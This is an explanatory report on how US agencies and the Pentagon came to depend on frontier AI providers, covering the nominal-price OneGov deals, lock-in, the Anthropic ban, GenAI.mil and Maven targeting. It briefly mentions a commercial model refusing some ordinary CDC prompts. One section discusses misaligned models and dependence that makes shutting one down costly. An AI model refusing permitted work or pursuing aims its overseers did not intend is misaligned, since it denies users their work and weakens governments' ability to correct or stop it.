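# Governments and militaries as dependent customers of frontier AI providers

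## What does it mean for a government to depend on an AI provider?

A frontier AI provider is a company that develops and sells the most capable general-purpose AI models. American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026). Their main product is the large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to write, summarise, analyse and code on request. When a customer connects it to other software, it can also carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Since 2025 commercial models have spread through American government offices and into intelligence analysis and military planning. The best documented customer is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

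A government that buys frontier AI models is also the one that would have to order a dangerous model out of service. Being a customer might make that order harder to give. How much harder depends on what the government bought, who controls it, and what would stop working without it.

### What a provider sells, and who controls it

The simplest purchase is a seat, meaning one employee's account in a chat product. The employee types a question into a web page, and the model answers from servers that the provider or a cloud company runs. The provider decides which version of the model answers and what it refuses. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The Northern District of California's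 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal trial court's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon and other agencies, describes the episode.

Some agencies control access to the models through their own portals. The Pentagon runs GenAI.mil, which gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, runs USAi. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, the GSA announced the same day that it would suspend every Anthropic model on USAi.

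Access through a programming interface (an API) lets the customer's own software send text to a model and act on the reply. The model usually still runs on someone else's machines, so the customer gains little control over it. But the customer builds more around it, including instructions worded for that particular model, connections to databases, tests and working habits. Defence contractors also buy access this way and sell products that use the models, so an agency can end up relying on a model it never bought. For example, the Maven Smart System, military intelligence and targeting software from the company Palantir, contains commercial language models.

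On classified networks, which the government keeps apart from the public internet, the provider may hand over a copy of its model. The Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that once Anthropic supplies its model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It was also undisputed that Anthropic's rules against certain uses were a contractual promise it had no technical means of enforcing, and that it cannot push out updates as a software company would, because a better version is a whole new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

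A provider in this position can withhold new models, though it cannot shut off the one the customer already uses. Because the lead in the field changes every few months, a customer cut off from new versions would fall behind fairly quickly.

Other classified deployments leave the provider with much more control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which the company runs the safety software around the model and updates the classifiers that check whether a use crosses one of its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government's staff, and the company could end the contract if the government broke its terms. Two analysts doing the same job with different models can therefore depend on their suppliers in quite different ways.

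### Dependence, switching cost and lock-in

Operational dependence means that a customer cannot stop using a product without losing, for some time, the ability to do work it considers necessary. Switching cost is the money, time and lost performance involved in moving from one supplier to another. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

Dependence on AI and high switching costs usually occur together, but a government can have one without the other. An office with three interchangeable chatbots has almost no switching costs, but if its staff have forgotten how to do the work by hand, it still depends deeply on AI models in general, though not on any one company. An agency can also be stuck in a long contract for a tool it could drop tomorrow without anyone noticing. The difference matters a lot in a shutdown, because switching costs only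 reflect how hard it is to move to another provider, not how well a government could work without any model at all.

Four signs give a rough idea of how dependent an office is: the share of a task the model does, the time needed to replace it, whether staff could still do the work without it, and whether an approved alternative exists.

How much of a task the model does varies widely within one department. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress. If someone who knows the subject checks and rewrites the draft, the model is a convenience. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed more demanding work, including intelligence analysis and simulation, and called these applications "mission-critical". A seller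 has a commercial interest in describing its product that way, but losing help with intelligence analysis would clearly do more harm than losing help with first drafts.

Replacing an AI model takes longer than installing the new one. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but retraining people who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer. Approving a new model also takes time. The Pentagon spent months on security testing before it cleared a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), which is less demanding than classified work.

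The hardest thing for outsiders to judge is whether staff could still do the work without the model. An office that bought a model last year probably still employs people who remember the old procedure. After five years, some of them have left, the budget has adjusted to a smaller team, and the written instructions describe software that no longer exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep its legal authority and its physical access to a system but still find it difficult to intervene, because it has no workable fallback. The obvious test is to turn the model off for a day and check whether staff can do the work.

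A government customer can switch only to an approved alternative. A better model on the open market doesn't help an analyst whose network doesn't allow it, and a model that passes every security check may still do the job worse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said in September 2026 that about 90% of the move from Claude to other companies' models on classified systems was complete. A month later, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

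The number of users doesn't measure how much a government depends on an AI provider. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the Pentagon platform's total as of July 2026, but that count doesn't show how often people log in or what for. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the platform at the end of August. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API access, no way to build agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and no connection to an inbox. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. If Gemini disappeared from the platform overnight, most users could open another model or write the memo themselves.

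A hypothetical targeting cell of twenty people picks out and checks targets for a commander. A model inside their software reads incoming reports and proposes candidates. The commander's plans assume the pace this allows, the cell has lost half its staff since the model arrived, and its network allows no other model. If the model were removed, most of the cell's output would stop the same day. Unlike a typical GenAI.mil user writing a memo, who shows none of the four signs of dependence, this cell shows all of them.

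### Leaving, banning and shutting down

In a customer exit, a government decides to stop its own use of a provider's models, while the provider stays in business. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions on military use, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon and agencies in a similar position were given six months to do so. Several civilian agencies cut access within days. Nobody in the lawsuit disputed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

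A ban can also bind contractors. About an hour after Trump's order, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal measure that followed was a narrower supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which bars its products from covered defence work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as affecting customers only where they used Claude directly in a Pentagon contract. The Northern District of California found both the announcement and the designation unlawful in August. In September the federal appeals court in Washington left a parallel designation under another statute in place, with one judge dissenting, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department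 of War*.

A shutdown order is a legal command that a provider take one or all of its models out of service for everyone, including private companies and the public. Neither the ban nor the designation was close to a shutdown order. If anything, the government was pushing Anthropic to keep providing service. Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. A few days earlier, Hegseth had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

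A government customer's exit from an AI provider is only indirect evidence about how a shutdown would go. Both involve removing a model from working systems, so an exit shows how long that takes and what the agency loses in the meantime. It does not show how a government would act if it could not wait six months, or if hospitals and businesses relied on the same model and objected to the shutdown. The motive would also differ. The Pentagon left Anthropic over contract terms, three days after Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" directly to the company. Officials who believed a model was dangerous would have a much stronger reason to accept the losses, so the speed of an exit in a contract dispute does not prove how quickly they would act in an emergency.

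### The safety worry, and the opposite possibility

AI safety researchers worry about misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers and users did not intend. If signs of misalignment appeared after a model had spread through government, the state would have to act against a system its own agencies rely on. Officials would have to tell intelligence analysts and military planners to stop work, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, and the evidence for doing so would probably be incomplete. Because the loss would be certain and immediate while experts might still disagree about the danger, officials would be tempted to ask for more tests before acting.

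Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists dependence among the developments that could take away governments' option to restrain AI. As models become part of the economy, the military and daily life, restraint would cause more visible disruption, and Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse. Because nobody can tell where the point of no return lies, Barnett advises governments to act early. However, Barnett is mainly concerned with halting the training of new models and would let existing ones keep running, partly to limit the disruption. An order against a model already in use would not limit it in this way.

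*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case in which AI runs power grids, communications and finance, and switching it off might cause civilisation-scale damage. The Pentagon was far from that in 2026, if Michael's figure of 90% in a little over six months is right.

A government could also become dependent gradually, as AI models replace its staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve human interests largely because they depend on people, and that even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security services. If AI models took over those jobs, the state would have less reason to serve human interests and fewer people who could take the work back.

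Dependence could also lead a government to prepare for losing a provider, because an agency that uses a model every day learns where it fails and has good reason to fear losing it. A government that barely used AI would have little reason to pay for such preparations. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly take on models from several companies. It also directed them to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends going further, with independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and transitions tested in advance.

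NSPM-11 gives agencies a way to leave one AI provider for another, but its published text does not require any agency to stay able to work without a model. The memorandum's purpose is faster adoption. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security makes the relationship necessary. That provision is sensible for an agency in the middle of a mission, but it also shows how a government might put off acting against a supplier it still needs.

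## Why did US agencies get frontier models for a dollar or less, and what came after?

Civilian agencies have been able to get frontier models most cheaply through OneGov, the GSA programme that negotiates software terms for the whole federal government. GSA started it in April 2025. Before then, agencies mostly bought commercial software through resellers, which negotiated with each agency separately. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) described the approach as acting like one buyer for common needs, and reported 19 agreements in the first nine months.

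GSA negotiates a price and lists it on the Multiple Award Schedule, which Lawfare describes as a government-wide contracting programme for commercial products and services. Any eligible agency can then place an order. The OpenAI deal required little more than a price change to an existing contract. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and hears complaints about federal contracts, reports that the reseller Carahsoft had offered ChatGPT through its schedule contract since June 2024 and that GSA modified the contract's price list in August 2025. A year's subscription had cost $191 per user, a GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Under the new price, $1 covered everyone in an agency.

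Other companies followed within weeks. These were the main AI offers of 2025, as GSA announced them:

| Provider | Product | Announced | Price | Who could use it | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | 6 August 2025 | $1 per agency | Executive branch | One year; later 30 September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | 12 August 2025 | $1 per agency | Executive branch, Congress and the courts | Up to one year |
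| Google | Gemini for Government | 21 August 2025 | $0.47 per agency | Federal agencies | "Through 2026" |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 2 September 2025 | Free for up to 12 months | Agencies with Microsoft's G5 licence | Sign-up until September 2026 |
| Meta | Llama | 22 September 2025 | Free | All federal departments and agencies | None |
| xAI | Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | 25 September 2025 | $0.42 per agency | Federal agencies | March 2027 |
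| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro for Government | 19 November 2025 | $0.25 per agency | Federal agencies | 18 months; GSA now lists March 2027 |

OpenAI's one-dollar offer included unlimited use of its advanced models for only 60 days, according to GSA. *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, published by Carahsoft, lists the credits, training and support packages lasting up to a year that an agency could buy after that. Anthropic also promised technical help to integrate Claude into agencies' daily tasks, according to GSA, and xAI committed engineers to do the same for Grok, according to GSA (2025). Free engineering makes a tool more useful but also harder to remove.

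Besides chat, Google's bundle included search across an agency's documents, video generation and a way for staff to build their own agents, according to GSA. Microsoft aimed its free year at customers who already paid for G5, a government licence with extra security features, and GSA said those customers would get "substantial discounts" in later years.

Meta's Llama was already free to anyone, so GSA's main contribution was to check that it met federal requirements. GSA (2025) presented Llama as a way to rely less on closed providers, because an agency can run the model itself and keep control of the data. Perplexity's product is less useful to an agency that wants a backup supplier, because it runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Perplexity's own (GSA, 2025). An outage at either company could therefore affect it too.

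### How many people use the models, and how much has the government saved?

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's Office of IT Products, gave those figures, and FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers* (2026) repeated them in August. One order can cover a whole department, and the 3.4 million figure includes everyone with access, whether or not they have ever opened the program.

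The providers' own numbers come only slightly closer to measuring use. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over a million users across federal, state and local government. A few weeks later, MeriTalk (2026) reported the company as saying that more than a million government employees had access, which is a weaker claim. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations were using Claude, that weekly users of the company's government product had grown about eightfold since February, and that usage in federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. Anthropic gave no starting numbers, so the growth could be from a few hundred people or from many thousands.

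The savings are even harder to determine. OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion by September 2026, roughly $1.4 billion of it through AI agreements, according to GSA (2026). The announcement includes no formula, but the spokesperson's $191 example suggests that GSA multiplies the old price by the number of people covered and subtracts the dollar. By that method, an agency with 10,000 staff saves $1.91 million on ChatGPT, even if it would never have paid full price and most of the staff never log in. GSA also asks companies that want to join OneGov to project "cost savings/avoidance", and avoidance includes money that nobody had planned to spend.

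Multiplying the old ChatGPT price by 3.5 million, GSA's latest figure for people with access, gives about $670 million. If GSA used this method, it must have also included other products or used higher prices.

The $1.4 billion is probably best read as an estimate of how large the discounts were. It does not show that federal budgets fell by that amount. GSA's projections have been unreliable before. It announced the Microsoft agreement with "potential savings" of $3.1 billion in the first year, but a year later it put the savings from all OneGov deals combined at a little over half of that. *GSA's OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025), an early article in Washington Technology, doubted that companies were giving up billions in revenue and suspected that they had worked out how to turn the discounts into growth. Its writer had asked GSA for the contract numbers to track the spending,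 but had received no response.

### A free trial or a loss leader?

GSA argues that the low prices make sense because federal buying is slow and AI changes fast. An official who must justify a $2 million purchase of an unfamiliar product has good reason to wait a year, but at $1 the official can let people try it. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition".

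Some agencies seem to have used the offers in this way. Geoffrey Sage, a NASA procurement official, said OneGov had been "tremendous" for proving the tools' value, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). Smeltzer said at the same event that some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, which suggests that a low public price can strengthen a buyer's bargaining position. She also said prices would "eventually increase".

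Jessica Tillipman, who oversees government procurement law studies at George Washington University, thinks the providers intended the price increase. In a March 2026 paper, Tillipman compared the offers to a loss leader, a product sold below cost to bring customers in. FedScoop quoted the paper's description of the promotional price as "a nominal cost that makes the transaction sound exciting and low risk". The larger costs come later, once the agency relies on the tool and has lost its bargaining position.

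Section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation calls this practice "buying-in", which it defines as making an offer below expected cost in the hope of recovering the loss later through contract changes or overpriced follow-on contracts. The rule does not ban low offers, but it requires contracting officers to make sure the seller does not recover the loss in those ways, for example by agreeing prices for later years at the start.

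The 2025 AI offers mostly did not set the price agencies would pay later. FedScoop reported at the time that OpenAI said agencies would have to sign a paid agreement after the first year or lose access, while Anthropic promised only to balance "accessibility with affordability". Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov* said Gemini customers "must renew at a per user price" but did not give the price.

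Tillipman expects agencies to stay with a supplier out of habit, rather than because they cannot get their records out of its format, as with older kinds of technological lock-in. Staff save projects and instructions in one product, learn its quirks, and find moving a nuisance. She said in a webinar that losing a Claude account with projects in it would make her weep.

If a rival product costs p a year and moving to it would cost s, the current supplier can charge up to p + s for a year before leaving saves the agency money in that year. As an invented example, suppose an agency has 10,000 users and each loses four hours to relearning, at a staff cost of $60 an hour. Then s is $2.4 million, which is more than the agency would have paid for a year of ChatGPT at the old price. An agency that plans to keep the new product for several years can spread s over all of them, so habit gives the supplier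 limited room to raise prices.

Tillipman warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." She therefore wanted them to act while they could still leave easily. Her proposals included binding prices for the period after the promotion, limits on pilots, and a running record of how dependent each agency was becoming.

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22, which it used to tell agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI, with contract terms on matters such as data transfer and clear pricing. GSA cited the memorandum when it announced the OpenAI and Anthropic deals, but neither announcement gave a second-year price or described any help with switching suppliers. Press releases leave a lot out, so the contracts may well protect agencies better than the announcements suggest.

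GSA writes the blanket terms of those contracts, but the agencies use the product. Mike Horton, formerly the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer, told FedScoop that a contract should be based on what a particular agency needs its contractor to do. Other current and former officials worried that it would be unclear which agency was supposed to hold the companies to their promises.

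### Ask Sage's protests

Ask Sage, a small Virginia competitor that sells generative AI products to government agencies and other organisations, tried to stop the deals. It filed a protest with GAO on 15 August 2025, nine days after GSA announced the ChatGPT offer, then another against the Claude offer and a third against Google's. Ask Sage argued that the products did not meet federal security requirements, that the prices broke the rules for commercial items, and that the deals bypassed competition and risked lock-in, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

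GAO dismissed the OpenAI and Anthropic protests in December without deciding whether the claims were true. GAO reviews how agencies award contracts, but GSA had only changed a price in a contract that Carahsoft already held. GAO regards such a change as contract administration, which it generally does not review.

Ask Sage then argued that the change was so large that it went beyond the original contract. GAO recognises that exception, but only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract can use it. Ask Sage sold its products through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier and rejected this argument too. GAO dealt with the Anthropic offer in a parallel decision, and Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) confirmed that GAO had not ruled on any of the allegations.

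The result leaves a gap in the oversight of these deals, because rival AI companies that sell through a reseller have the strongest reason to object to a $1 price but cannot bring this kind of case. Carahsoft is in a better legal position to complain, but it was selling the discounted products. GAO has still not considered the lock-in argument on its merits.

### What agencies pay now

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers were all due to end on 30 September 2026. As of August, GSA had not published a plan for what would replace them.

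OpenAI was the first company to agree to new terms, in a 27-month agreement that GSA announced on 10 September and that runs from 1 October to the end of 2028. Agencies pay for the text the models read and write, measured in tokens (short pieces of words), at half the normal rate. There is no charge per user and no minimum order. OpenAI has waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms.

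Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) found further conditions in a summary on GSA's website, including most-favoured pricing protections, a requirement that OpenAI give GSA data on usage and savings, and a review after one year. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had predicted in December 2025 that companies would base their renewal prices on what agencies used during the promotion. The data should help GSA negotiate those prices, because a seller has an advantage if it alone knows exactly how much each office relies on its product.

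Anthropic took longer. It kept its offer of $1 per agency open for another month, until 31 October, as Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Four days before that deadline, and eight months after Trump's order to stop using Claude, it agreed to a 40% discount on usage, again with no minimum. Anthropic's announcement estimates the saving at $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, governments would be using $2.5 billion of Claude at normal prices and paying $1.5 billion for it. Anthropic apparently expects public bodies to become substantial customers.

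By late October, Google had extended its promotion to 15 November, and GSA's *Buy SI* price list, last updated on 25 November, now shows Gemini at $0.47 until February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) The xAI and Perplexity offers run until March 2027. The list also shows a platform fee and usage charges for the USAi portal, which used to be free.

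An agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1 for the year at the promotional price and $1.91 million at the old ChatGPT price. Google's price for US agencies after the promotion isn't public, but Google Cloud (2026) offered the British government its standard Gemini Enterprise licence at $35 per user per month, which would be $4.2 million a year for 10,000 users. Its cheapest licence would cost $840,000 and its most expensive $7.2 million. The American bundle is a different product, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

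OpenAI's new terms set no price per user. They waive the licence fee, which alone would have been $1.8 million a year, and charge the agency for usage at half the normal rates. The bill would reach the old $1.91 million if the average user consumed about $32 of ChatGPT a month at normal rates.

An average can hide large differences between users. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 users are programmers and analysts who each use $100 a month, while the other 9,000 use $5 each. The agency would pay $870,000 a year, more than two-thirds of it for the heavy users. If these heavy users started running coding agents all day and their usage rose tenfold, the annual bill would pass $6 million. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites the research firms Gartner and Forrester, which both warn that charging by usage makes costs hard to predict.

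So far, Tillipman's forecast is about half right. Prices rose sharply from almost nothing, as everyone expected, but agencies kept large discounts and avoided minimum orders. Competition from Google, xAI and Perplexity probably helped, because they were still charging less than a dollar and GSA could send its customers to them instead. The forecast faces a harder test when the new agreements expire around the end of 2028, after agencies have had three years to build the models into their work. The published terms also fix the discount rather than the dollar price, so agencies could still pay more if the companies raise their normal rates.

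### Would civilian work stop without the models?

Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026) covers a paper on the end of the discounts from the Center for Procurement Advocacy, whose members include Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The group warned that agencies might keep deployments small, delay expanding them, or drop useful tools because nobody had budgeted for the full price. It said some agencies had been cautious from the beginning for this reason.

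The group has an interest in this issue because it wants agencies to buy through platforms that carry many models, and several of its members sell such platforms. Even so, an agency that can drop a tool when the money runs out was not operationally dependent on it. Several civilian agencies had also stopped using Claude within days in February.

Staff may keep using an AI tool after their agency drops it. FedScoop cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. This suggests that habits can outlast a contract, as Tillipman expects. An employee used to writing with a chatbot could continue at home or on a phone. The agency's withdrawal from a provider would then look more complete than it was, and government data would end up in places the agency doesn't control.

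The best evidence of what agencies would lose without these models comes from the companies, which naturally choose their successes. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) reports that Pennsylvania state employees in a pilot saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. Anthropic describes a state developer who used Claude to move nearly 900 software functions to a new framework in two days, when the plan had allowed a month. Without Claude, the job would have taken the month, and such delays would add up across thousands of offices, but the state would still have got its software. Neither account describes work that would stop the same day, as the targeting cell's output would.

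Cybersecurity is the most likely exception. Anthropic also reports that a state's technology chief credited Claude with cutting the response to a ransomware attack (in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment) from the usual two or three days to eight minutes. It says a federal security team used its Claude Mythos model to find and fix a flaw that human testers had missed a month earlier and that could have let an attacker take over a critical system. Attackers would continue while a department went back to its old methods, and they may have AI models of their own. A civilian agency that lost its model during an attack could suffer damage that catching up later would not repair.

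## What did the Defense Department buy, and how far did the models enter its work?

While civilian agencies were paying a dollar or less, the Pentagon announced AI agreements that sounded far bigger, worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI received one on 16 June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received theirs on 14 July.

The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon initially committed only about 1% of it. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), a daily notice of new awards, lists $1,999,998 in committed funds for each of the three companies that received agreements in July. (xAI's agreement is apparently listed under the name AIQ Phase LLC.) The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) gives the same sum for OpenAI. The four commitments total about $8 million, against a combined ceiling of $800 million.

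OpenAI's share had barely changed by the following spring. *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a record of the award kept by the contract-tracking company HigherGov, still showed $2 million committed at the end of March 2026. An amendment had extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar. The record would not include money the Pentagon spent on the same models through other contractors.

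The Pentagon used "other transaction agreements", a type of contract for developing prototypes. Its contracting officials negotiate each agreement's terms instead of applying the standard federal ones, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). This flexibility suits a buyer that doesn't yet know exactly what it wants, which was roughly the Pentagon's position.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards. In its announcement, CDAO (2025) asked for AI agents to help with combat, intelligence and office work. OpenAI was to test ways to improve service members' access to health care, the handling of purchasing data, and cyber defence. Anthropic was to work with military staff to find promising uses, then build prototypes further trained on the department's data. Google's offer included its own AI chips and systems cut off from the internet,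 according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*.

These agreements probably did little to make the Pentagon dependent on anyone. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit that March, describes eight months of scoping possible uses, with a prototype to follow "eventually". Other contractors had begun bringing Claude into the Pentagon's classified systems in 2024.

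CDAO's announcement also listed places where military staff could already use commercial models, including the Maven Smart System, the Advana data platform, and an Army workspace that ran on Ask Sage, the company that protested against the $1 deals a month later.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and opened it to military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. They can chat with the model, ask questions about documents they upload, and have it check its answers against Google Search. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) puts the platform at Impact Level 5, the highest security level for sensitive but unclassified data. Staff may use it for internal documents, but not for classified war plans or intelligence.

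Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). MeriTalk reported that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users by June 2026 and that about half of the department's personnel had tried it by the end of August. Michael blamed the slow start on unclear rules and on people not knowing where to find the tools.

The average user didn't use the platform much. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) relayed official figures of 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per person in a little over five months, or fewer than two a week. Many people had joined late, so regular users must have been more active than the average, but most of the workforce is unlikely to have relied on a tool it used so rarely. The work was mostly administrative, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from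 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on 31 August with features that could make users more attached to one product. ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version, keeps the files and conversations of a long project together, and staff can set it up for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms. Grok has reusable "playbooks" meant to preserve an office's knowledge, Vincent reported. Tillipman's worry about staff being unwilling to move their saved projects applies to these products too, although anyone starting a new project can now choose among three companies.

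The limits that one official described to Vincent in September make deep dependence less likely. An office cannot build its own software around the model without a programming interface, and because the model is not connected to the inbox, employees have to copy text in and out by hand and so still see each step of the job.

The same official's complaint about being unable to build agents is harder to reconcile with other evidence. The Pentagon had counted more than 870,000 agent sessions by May, and in July a GenAI.mil team taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. Perhaps the official's office lacked the feature, or the official meant agents that can act in other programs.

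Managers' orders may make staff dependent on AI faster than the software itself does. Another official told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring any work into the office without running it through AI at least once, to make them learn a new skill. If such orders last for years, though, new employees may never learn to do the work without it.

### How Maven turns sensor data into a list of targets

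The deepest use of commercial models is on classified networks, in the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public account of how the system works.

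Before Project Maven, the military collected far more data than its analysts could look at. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, said analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

Put together from several public accounts, the process runs roughly like this:

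1. Drones, satellites, radar and intercepted communications supply data, along with written reports. Palantir's software brings the different formats together on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. This step needs no language model.
2. Computer-vision models, a type of AI that recognises objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
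3. Maven compares new information with the military's existing databases. Intelligence staff build these, including lists of schools and other places that forces must not strike.
4. The language model works mainly with text. It summarises documents, answers analysts' questions, and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. It can also suggest what an enemy intends and what US forces might do next.
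5. Maven produces a list of possible targets, which a commander can sort by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank by importance. Published accounts disagree about how much of this the language model does.
6. A recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft or other forces that could strike a target, and compares them by time, distance and fuel.
7. A weapons specialist matches munitions to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and the commander decides. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target.

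After a strike, Maven helps staff assess the damage and draw up the next list of targets. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers also check preselected targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack.

Maven saves a lot of labour. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The hypothetical cell of twenty in the first section is therefore plausible. But the corps reached this result before Claude was added to Maven, so most of the saving came from older parts of the system.

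The best available estimate of what language models added comes from an unnamed intelligence official in *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. The official said computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it another five times faster, but no published measurements support this. If the two gains multiply, a cell that once processed 10 targets a day could process 100 with computer vision and 500 with a language model as well. Without the language model, the cell would still be ten times faster than it was originally, but a commander whose plan assumes 500 targets a day would lose 80% of them.

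### How Claude became the only model in use

Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. Maven gets its language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets commercial customers choose from a catalogue of models. Far fewer models were available on classified networks, where Anthropic was the first frontier company to offer a model.

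In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic said they refused less often when working with classified material, and were better with intelligence documents, relevant languages and cybersecurity data. According to the company's complaint, its government terms also allow Claude to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which its civilian terms forbid. These accommodations make Claude harder to replace, because another provider would have to allow the same work and have models capable of doing it.

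Maven's users can also build their own applications on top of the model. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes one tool for making assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and a no-code tool for building functions that use a language model. An assistant whose instructions work well with Claude may behave differently with ChatGPT, so its users would have to test it again if they switched models. Headquarters may not know how many of these assistants exist.

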